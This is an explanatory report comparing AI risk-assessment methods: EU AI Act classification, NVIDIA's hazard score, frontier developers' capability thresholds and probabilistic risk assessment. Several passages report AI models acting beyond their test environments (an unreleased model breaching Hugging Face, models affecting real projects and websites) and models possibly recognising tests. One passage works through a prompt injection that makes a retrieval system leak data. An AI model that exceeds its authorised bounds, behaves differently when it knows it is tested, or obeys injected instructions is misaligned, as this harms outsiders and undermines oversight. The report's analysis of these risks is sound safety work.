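The agency responds by continuing all payments until a second caseworker confirms a flag, and the supplier retrains the model. If retraining cuts the error rate for people with several employers to 1.5%, the average falls to 0.8%. If caseworkers also go back to missing one wrong flag in 100, about 160 wrongful stops a year remain, or eight per 100,000 claims. The rating should stay provisional until another audit confirms this forecast.

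The recession exposed a weakness that existed at launch, when one group's error rate was already 11 times the other's. Testing by type of employment could have revealed this before anyone lost a payment.

### The draft European standard and the postponed dates

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18228, a risk management standard to support the Act. The draft went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, and publication is forecast for 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the enquiry goes well, the standard may skip the usual final vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

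The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, so two suppliers could set very different limits for the same software, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001. The draft uses the Act's definition of risk. According to a note to its definition of severity, severity need not be numerical. Under another note, probability includes people's exposure to a hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the benefits software, a claimant's chance of getting a wrong flag corrected before rent is due would therefore count toward probability, though many assessors would have put it under severity.

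The draft is firmer about what counts as harm. It treats interference with a fundamental right as a harm even if the person loses nothing and never learns of it, as with covert surveillance. A provider therefore can't rate a privacy violation as harmless just because nobody complained. This is close to Malgieri and Santos's view of rights. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the draft excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the supplier can't offset hardship for claimants against its own legal costs.

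The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Once such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that systems that conform to it meet the corresponding requirements.

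The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions about public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. If prEN 18228 is published on the forecast date, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to adopt it.

### Whether people classify systems consistently

These duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk. Under the Act, a system can qualify in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. It can also have a use listed in Annex III.

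The benefits software probably qualifies under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk of harm, but the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and scoring claimants for signs of fraud very likely counts as profiling. The supplier therefore probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that the software only prepares cases for a caseworker. Two competent lawyers should agree on this, but a product manager who missed the rule on profiling might think the software is exempt.

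An early study suggested that many systems are hard to classify under the Act. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, assessed 106 AI systems used in business against the draft Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but couldn't classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the final Act has different wording, including the exemptions in Article 6(3).

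*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) tested the Act's final wording with 78 employees of a large industrial company, who used an online tool to work through a decision tree of questions about the Act. In the first phase, 11 people classified systems from their own work while researchers watched, and only half of those who later answered a questionnaire felt confident using the tool without help. Some participants got the questions on banned practices wrong because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use. This mistake is easy to make because Article 9 requires providers to consider misuse once a system is classified as high-risk.

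In the second phase, 67 people used the tool alone, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of 20 laws, which few engineers have. The term "safety component" also caused difficulty because the Act defines it differently from some of those laws. The study measured difficulty and confidence but did not measure whether people who classify the same system agree.

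Automated classification gives a rough idea of how well an assessor could classify systems from the wording alone. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports results for an AI system that sorted generated scenarios into the Act's risk levels. The system identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it classified as high-risk had that label. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where the choice could depend on keywords. These figures probably overstate how well the same approach would work in a company, because real systems are messier than test scenarios.

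The European Commission is trying to narrow the differences with worked examples. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, describe systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. This approach is promising because Schnitzer and colleagues found that users of their tool opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. The guidelines are not binding, however. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

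### Fixed categories and the size of the risk

Assessors could classify systems with perfect consistency and still misjudge their risk. In *AI Risk Assessment: A Scenario-Based, Proportional Methodology for the AI Act* (2024), Claudio Novelli and colleagues criticise the Act for sorting systems mainly by broad field of application. They propose assessing specific scenarios instead, using a framework adapted from climate research that considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how well they can respond.

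The benefits software is in the same category whether a town uses it for 50 claims a year or a national agency uses it for 2 million, although the expected number of wrongful stops is 40,000 times higher for the agency. A system outside Annex III could also slightly harm millions of people without ever becoming high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each have a small effect on a user's mental health.

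The main argument for fixed categories is legal certainty. A provider can look up its intended use before it spends money on development, and a regulator can check the classification without repeating a risk calculation. The evidence on risk hacking strengthens this argument, because a provider that could leave the category by producing a low enough risk estimate would have a reason to choose a method that produces one. A scenario-based test would be more accurate if applied honestly, but it would also be easier to manipulate.

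That argument supports fixed categories for deciding who must do an assessment, but not for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 already lets providers of high-risk systems take account of scale, so the small town's supplier can justify simpler safeguards. Article 9 doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk category, so there is no equivalent correction for them. The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they fall within its existing fields and pose at least as much risk as those already listed, but this takes time, and people may be harmed first.

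Legal certainty also depends on users being able to tell which category applies. If the 40% of cases that appliedAI found unclear had stayed unclear under the final Act, the categories would have offered much less certainty than their supporters claim. The exemptions in Article 6(3) may have settled some of those cases, but to apply them providers must judge whether a risk is "significant", the kind of judgment that fixed categories were supposed to avoid.

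## Frontier AI developers' hazard scores and capability thresholds

A list of high-risk uses suits software with one stated purpose, such as flagging benefit claims, but is less suited to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single frontier model can write code, answer medical questions and explain laboratory methods. Several companies have therefore published their own assessment methods, which follow two main designs. NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64. Anthropic and OpenAI instead assess whether a model has reached a capability that could enable severe harm, and choose safeguards accordingly.

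### NVIDIA's score

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe NVIDIA's method. The company wasn't developing frontier models at the time, but the method also covers its other AI products. A preliminary assessment puts a model in one of five categories according to its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three counts. Healthcare is in category 3, defence in category 4, and any frontier model in category 5, which requires approval from an independent committee. A detailed assessment then scores each hazard:

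**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

| Component | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1; low: 2; medium: 3; high: 4 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5; intermittent: 1; permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative: 0.5; rapid: 1; instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5; hard to detect: 1; latent fault: 2 |
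| Predictability | Localized: 0.5; uniform: 1; random: 2 |

Duration and speed of onset together make up severity. Two officers might score a wrongly stopped benefit payment like this:

| Component | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High over a year: 4 | High over a year: 4 |
| Duration | Transient, because back pay arrives after six weeks: 0.5 | Permanent, because some claimants lose their homes: 2 |
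| Speed of onset | Instantaneous: 2 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Hard to detect, because someone has to appeal: 1 | Latent, because caseworkers approve flags unread: 2 |
| Predictability | Localized among people who move often: 0.5 | Localized among people who move often: 0.5 |
| **Score** | 4 × 2.5 × 1.5 = **15** | 4 × 4 × 2.5 = **40** |

Both officers accept the same facts. If the first had rated frequency per claim, as "very low", the score would have been 3.75.

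NVIDIA's paper doesn't define the levels or describe how to choose between them. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact score for one risk offers little insight and that comparisons across models and types of risk are more useful. But comparisons also depend on consistent scoring. Without it, the ranking of two teams' products will partly reflect who scored them.

### What the score leaves out

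The score doesn't account for the number of people harmed. The benefits software gets the same score whether it wrongly stops 200 payments a year or 20,000, since "high probability" fits both. The table's closest term for the number of people harmed is "localized", which it uses for predictability.

The score also leaves out how bad the harm is for each person. A fault that instantly and permanently deletes someone's holiday photos has a severity of 4, and so does one that instantly kills a thousand people. A one-minute outage that starts without warning scores 2.5 for severity, the same as a slow poisoning that causes permanent injury. The preliminary category compensates a little by ranking healthcare above retail, but it determines who must approve the model and doesn't change the hazard's score.

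These omissions matter less when a team compares ordinary faults in a single product, because the users and the stakes are much the same. That may be closer to NVIDIA's purpose. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular domains and doesn't focus solely on catastrophes. The frequency scale is also a problem for catastrophes, because its top level is worth only four times its bottom one. A near-certain hazard can therefore score only four times as high as a one-in-a-million hazard.

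NVIDIA's example, a template for recording the risk of disinformation, has an initial score of 49. The formula can't produce that number, and the nearest possible score is 48. Three controls then bring the score down to 5. Blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the content easier to detect. Starting from 48, these controls can only bring the score to 5 if blocking toxic prompts moves frequency from the highest level to the lowest. The largest part of the reduction depends on an assumption about that one filter, and the template has no column for evidence that the filter works.

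### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or help someone do, that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, a "High" capability increases an existing danger, such as by helping novices create known biological threats. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, such as by enabling experts to develop novel threats.

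The assessment has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.
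3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways in which severe harm could follow, match safeguards to each and measure how well the safeguards work.
4. The group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. For a Critical capability, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

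Likelihood matters little in the first two steps, which cover what the model can do, but becomes important in the last two, where OpenAI considers how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. In the government methods' terms, the threshold is a rough test of inherent risk, and the judgment about safeguards is a rating of residual risk.

### Severity, likelihood and review triggers compared

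Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses thresholds. OpenAI has a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The three differ as follows:

| | Anthropic, scaling policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
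| Likelihood | Risk left after safeguards, with no numerical limit | Chance of harm with safeguards in place, with no numerical limit | Estimates of probability and severity for three of four risk areas, with no numerical limit on probability |
| Review triggers | Every three to six months, and when a model is significantly more capable or, if used internally, significantly riskier | New frontier models, major new agents, changes in how people can use a model, unexpected gains in capability | Written conditions under which the reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold |

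An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would exceed the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. It would fall short of the threshold of thousands of deaths that OpenAI chose for its Preparedness Framework, and probably of Anthropic's threshold too.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* does not quantify severe harm in deaths or money. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a written safety case before launching the model externally. For capabilities in AI research, it extends these reviews to large internal deployments.

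The main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) express likelihood in terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", the kind of wording that Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted so differently. The report also combines four arguments to rate the danger of severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Each argument supports a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the combined rating is "very unlikely".

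Several arguments can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them does, but only if they are largely independent. If each argument cut the odds of danger by a factor of four, four independent arguments would cut them by a factor of 256. Four arguments with a common flaw might together cut the odds little more than one would. A common flaw is plausible here, because Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could weaken both the evidence from its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones.

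Anthropic's schedule is the strictest of the three, because OpenAI's triggers depend on someone noticing a change. But Anthropic's deadline for internal models has a weakness, because the 30 days it has to publish an analysis start only when it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, which may be well after staff begin using the model.

### The case for thresholds

There is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Suppose experts put the yearly chance that a model helps someone kill 10,000 people at anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The expected number of deaths would then range from 0.1 to 100 a year, so a company could not tell whether the model met a limit of one expected death a year. Probabilistic modelling and structured expert estimates may narrow the range, but the company has to decide about its next model in the meantime,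 and it can at least test whether that model can do the dangerous task.

A capability threshold also lets a company act before it is sure that a model has crossed it. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as its first at the Critical level, able with the right tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI could slow the work before anyone had estimated how many attackers would use the model or how often they would succeed.

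### The case against thresholds

The same episode exposed a gap in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at a Critical capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but didn't specify them in advance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level.

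Thresholds also contain judgments of likelihood and severity, in words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". A model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to two in a million has doubled that chance, but assessors could disagree about whether the increase is meaningful. The answer also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, treats the choice of baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

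As models improve, it becomes harder to show that they are below a threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a company treats every doubtful case as a crossing, it will eventually classify most new models as above the threshold, which will no longer separate the more dangerous ones from the rest.

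Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is more precise. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, combined progress is ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold. Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

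Even so, assessors reached different views. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its AI research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Yet according to the documentation for its newest model, dated the day before the filing, that model probably hadn't met the threshold.

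Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing covered expected future models and the company's overall progress, while the other document covered a single model. The disagreement with METR also shows that two assessors can agree on the size of a risk but disagree about a threshold. A study that measured agreement only on thresholds would have missed their agreement on the size of the risk.

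Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences at Anthropic than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. That is a real problem, but the change makes it much harder to predict how the company will respond when a model crosses a threshold.

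Anthropic can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that its own safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

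On balance, thresholds work well as review triggers, since a company can test for a capability long before it can estimate a probability. They are poor acceptance limits because crossing one doesn't show how much risk remains, and a company still needs a separate rule for how much risk it will accept.

### An outside rating of the frameworks

Most companies lack such a rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

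Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, 75% for governance, and only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have fewer good examples to copy for likelihood, severity and acceptance limits.

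The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had helped develop in earlier work. The scores also involve subjective judgment, and they measure written commitments, so a company that is careful in practice could score poorly because its document is vague. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score may no longer apply.

California's law may encourage large developers to write vague frameworks, because the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. A company that promises a specific test every three months is easier to fine than one that promises to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

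### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduces that incentive by specifying what a framework must contain. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects. These rules are separate from the Article 9 duties on high-risk systems. Its safety chapter includes these commitments:

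- **Risk modelling:** the developer works out scenarios in which the model could lead to each systemic risk.
- **Estimates:** it estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words, for example as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution.
- **Acceptance criteria:** it defines measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, adds a safety margin and explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must act before going further.
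- **Updates:** it reviews its framework at least once a year. It updates its report on a model when something undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

The Code calls for an estimate of probability, which a threshold does not include, but it allows "unlikely" as an answer, so the results may be as hard to compare as HUDERIA's.

OpenAI's governance framework shows how a company can apply the Code. It has three tiers each for cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model, most of which it calls exploratory. OpenAI is still developing an approach to the fourth risk, harmful manipulation. It says that it estimates risks with these tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A tier describes what a model can do, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people have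 access, what they intend and how strong the safeguards are. A regulator would learn more if the company published a probability range beside each tier, even a wide one.

### Harm before release

Assessing a model only at release is too late to prevent some harms. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in an incident that arose from a model evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

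Other testers also reported that models had affected systems outside their tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that one of Anthropic's models had acted against a real software project during a July 2026 test. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The institute found that no harm had resulted, and Anthropic called the impact minimal.

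Testing can be riskier than ordinary use because testers often remove safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, tests versions of a model that almost never refuse requests, because refusals could hide a dangerous capability. The released product's residual risk rating therefore doesn't apply to the test, where the risk is closer to the inherent risk and only the barriers around the test environment reduce it.

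The stages at which companies assess risk should reflect this. OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities covers development, but only once the company knows or forecasts that a model has them, and many tests are run to find out whether it does. It would be safer to require an assessment before a model can first run code or reach the internet, whatever its expected capability. The testers would write down what the model could reach if the barriers failed, rate the harm to outsiders and name someone with the authority to stop the test. An outside evaluator would need to do the same for its own environment, because the developer's assessment won't cover it.

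## Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

A capability threshold shows that a model could help cause a disaster, but not how likely the disaster is. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have a similar problem, because they can't wait for enough accidents to calculate how often accidents happen. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which splits an accident into steps, estimates a probability for each step and combines the estimates.

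The first large application of probabilistic risk assessment was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a starting event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system that may work or fail. A fault tree begins with a failure and works back to its causes, showing which are enough on their own to produce it and which must occur together.

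Critics disputed the study's probabilities. But according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident followed this pattern four years later. This history suggests that PRA can find a system's weak points even when its estimate of total risk is unreliable. The Commission set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

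### A three-step chain

Earlier examples assumed a 4% chance that a faulty update to the benefits software would wrongly stop 200,000 payments. An event tree can show how an estimate like this might be derived. Suppose that in a given year there is a 40% chance that the supplier produces one faulty update. The supplier's tests miss 20% of faults, and an alarm that monitors stopped payments misses 10%. If these steps are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8%.

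Now suppose that the tests and the alarm rely on the same old claims, few of which come from people with several employers. Both can then miss a fault that mainly affects this group. The alarm misses half of the faults that the tests miss. It still misses only 10% of all faults (0.2 × 0.5), so a trial of the alarm alone wouldn't reveal the problem. But the chance that the whole chain occurs is now 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4%.

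| Outcome over a year | Payments wrongly stopped | Chance if the steps are independent | Chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty update | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Tests catch the fault | 0 | 32% | 32% |
| Alarm catches it after a day | 2,000 | 7.2% | 4% |
| Tests and alarm both miss it | 200,000 | 0.8% | 4% |
| **Average number of payments stopped** | | **1,744** | **8,080** |

The shared cause makes the worst outcome five times as likely. Without an alarm, the chance of that outcome would be 8%. An independent alarm would cut that chance by nine-tenths, but this one cuts it by only half.

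The inputs are uncertain too. If each probability in the 4% chain could be half or double its estimate, the total could be from 0.5% to 32%. Analysts often handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of totals. The extremes are rare if the errors are independent, but a shared mistake, such as too much trust in the supplier, would make them more common.

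Risk models with more parameters have many more possible dependencies. Five parameters form ten pairs, while ten form 45, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Most current AI risk models treat parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

### Listing hazards by aspects of the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI, developed at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit. Assessors work through it in a spreadsheet. It covers many risks in moderate depth because its designers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

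A conventional PRA can start from a list of parts that might break. An AI model doesn't divide neatly into such parts, so assessors go through a list of the system's aspects, in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about risky subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology.
- **Affordances:** what its surroundings let it do, including its access to tools and the speed at which it runs.
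- **Impact domains:** where the harm ends up, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

These categories contain ten groups and about 60 individual aspects. An organisation chooses one of 11 protocols, which range from a quick pass through the groups to a study of each aspect and how it interacts with others.

Assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and consider what harm becomes possible. An assistant that drafts letters to people claiming benefits may do little damage while staff send them. If the assistant could send unlimited letters itself, one mistake could reach 2 million people before anyone noticed.

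Assessors also consider both harm from incompetence, such as a model inventing a medical dose, and harm from competence, such as a model planning an effective fraud for a criminal. This is useful because accuracy tests mostly detect incompetence. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, similarly argues that safety engineering must cover harm from what a system is intended to do.

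### One path from system to harm

The starting event in a factory PRA may be a broken machine. The web page *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, from the PRA for AI project, lists equivalents for AI, including a bypass of a model's safeguards, retraining that changes its behaviour, and a sudden jump in capability. Assessors then trace a path with six elements, working either forward from the system or backward from the harm.

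Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the path with an AI system that consults a store of documents before it answers:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its store |
| First hazard | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and stores it |
| How the risk spreads | An ordinary query brings up the document, and the system follows the instructions |
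| Final hazard | The system sends sensitive data to an outsider |
| Where the harm occurs | People's privacy and security |

They don't score this example, but an assessor might estimate a 50% chance that an attacker submits such a document within a year, a 20% chance that a submitted document gets past the filters and into the store, and a 30% chance that the system then leaks data. The last figure might come from testers who had tried similar attacks. The chance of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3%.

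### Severity and likelihood bands

The framework has six severity levels and nine likelihood levels, and a table turns each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This extract shows three of the likelihood levels:

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Risk level if likelihood is 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 4 | 3 | 0 |
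| Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | 9 | 8 | 6 |

If the data leak would cost $50 million, its severity is marginal. A 3% likelihood then gives a risk level of 4, as does any likelihood of 1% or more.

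These scales have advantages over the words in Australia's tool. Assessors can compare an estimate with a number of deaths or dollars. Each likelihood level is also generally ten times the one below, much as Levine recommended for risk matrices, so small probabilities of catastrophe get different ratings. Australia's pilot scale put everything below 5% in one band.

However, the published tables contain some errors. The damage threshold for "devastating" should probably be $400 billion, since four of the other five levels equate one death with $10 million. As printed, a loss of $100 billion is devastating, but with the likely correction it would be only severe. The threshold for job losses falls from 12 million people at the devastating level to 15,000 at the extreme level, which must also be a mistake.

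Some of the examples meant to help assessors judge likelihood are in the wrong band. Getting seven heads in a row has a 1 in 128 chance, but the table puts it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Rolling a double six three times running has a 1 in 46,656 chance, but the table puts it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table also has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor who thinks a global catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance must choose between neighbouring bands with risk levels of 6 and 0.

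The period is ambiguous too. The main text defines likelihood over the period of the assessment, such as a year, but the likelihood table describes odds "per attempt". Suppose an attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success and criminals try it 2,000 times a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 63%. For a tragic harm, the risk level is 3 if likelihood is measured per attempt and 5 if it is measured per year.

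Cox's criticism that risk matrices can give the same rating to very different risks also applies here. A 1% chance of one death has a risk level of 4 and 0.01 expected deaths. A just under 1 in 10 million chance of almost 500 million deaths has the same level but almost 50 expected deaths, about 5,000 times as many.

### Recording uncertainty and combining the estimates

For each path, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. They also record the system's version and how much access they had to it. If two teams disagree, a reader can then see whether they differed about the attacker, the filter or the harm a leak would cause.

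Team members make their estimates separately, then compare their reasons wherever the results differ significantly. They don't have to agree, and the final rating is the highest one left after discussion. Larger teams will therefore tend to produce higher ratings, as under Australia's rule for disagreements.

The spreadsheet produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It can also sort the scenarios into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Taking the highest level, as Australia's tool does, doesn't account for how risks add up. Suppose a system has 50 independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of severe harm and therefore a risk level of 5. The report card would show 5, but the chance that at least one scenario happens is 22%, which would have a risk level of 7. A separate table counts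 the scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice the problem, but the overall rating would still be too low.

### What trials have shown

Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts from high-risk fields who reviewed drafts of the framework liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and documents uncertainty. The reviewers also suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. The 2025 paper describes the spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing. That year, the project's website, PRA for AI, still listed a detailed case study of an AI model as a future addition.

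No published trial appears to have compared two teams' assessments of the same system, or compared the framework's estimates with later events. Jackson and colleagues, a group that includes Wisakanto, call the framework "robust and defensible" but give no test results for it. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn that its risk levels "may not be perfectly reproducible".

It is therefore unknown whether two teams would find the same scenarios, or whether they would choose the same bands if they did. A trial should test these two questions separately. Each team could first write its own scenarios, and researchers could count how many match. Both teams could then score the same set of scenarios.

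It is also unclear whether splitting a scenario into steps improves the estimate, since each extra step makes the question easier to answer but adds another chance of error. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the standard textbook on eliciting probabilities cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of detailed estimates, but their results may not apply to AI.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of an AI failure?

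Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is hard for a system that people use in so many ways. A scenario that nobody thinks of adds nothing to the total, so a poor search makes a system look safe. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that nobody can list every harm, but that going through the aspects should reveal more harms than a list of familiar risks would. They accept that their method can't guarantee safety or fully deal with unknown risks. Their claim about coverage is plausible, and researchers could test it by having teams assess an older model without knowing its history, then counting how many of its later incidents the teams had foreseen.

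Lack of data is a more basic difficulty. Nuclear engineers can count pump failures, but there are few records of AI-assisted disasters, and incident reports often don't show how much the AI contributed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use wide bands and several kinds of evidence, including tests that show a model lacks an ability the scenario requires. They also argue that waiting for disasters would be reckless, and that even a probability far below 1% can matter if the harm is large enough. That argument is a good reason to study a risk, but it doesn't help a company judge whether the risk is within an acceptance limit.

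The difficulty is smaller for systems with a narrow task. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers software that detects people on railway tracks. Engineers can define the environment where the software will run, draw test cases that represent it, and measure how often the software misses someone. Even so, showing with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one person in a million would take about 3 million independent tests without a miss. The result would apply only to the environment the tests represent.

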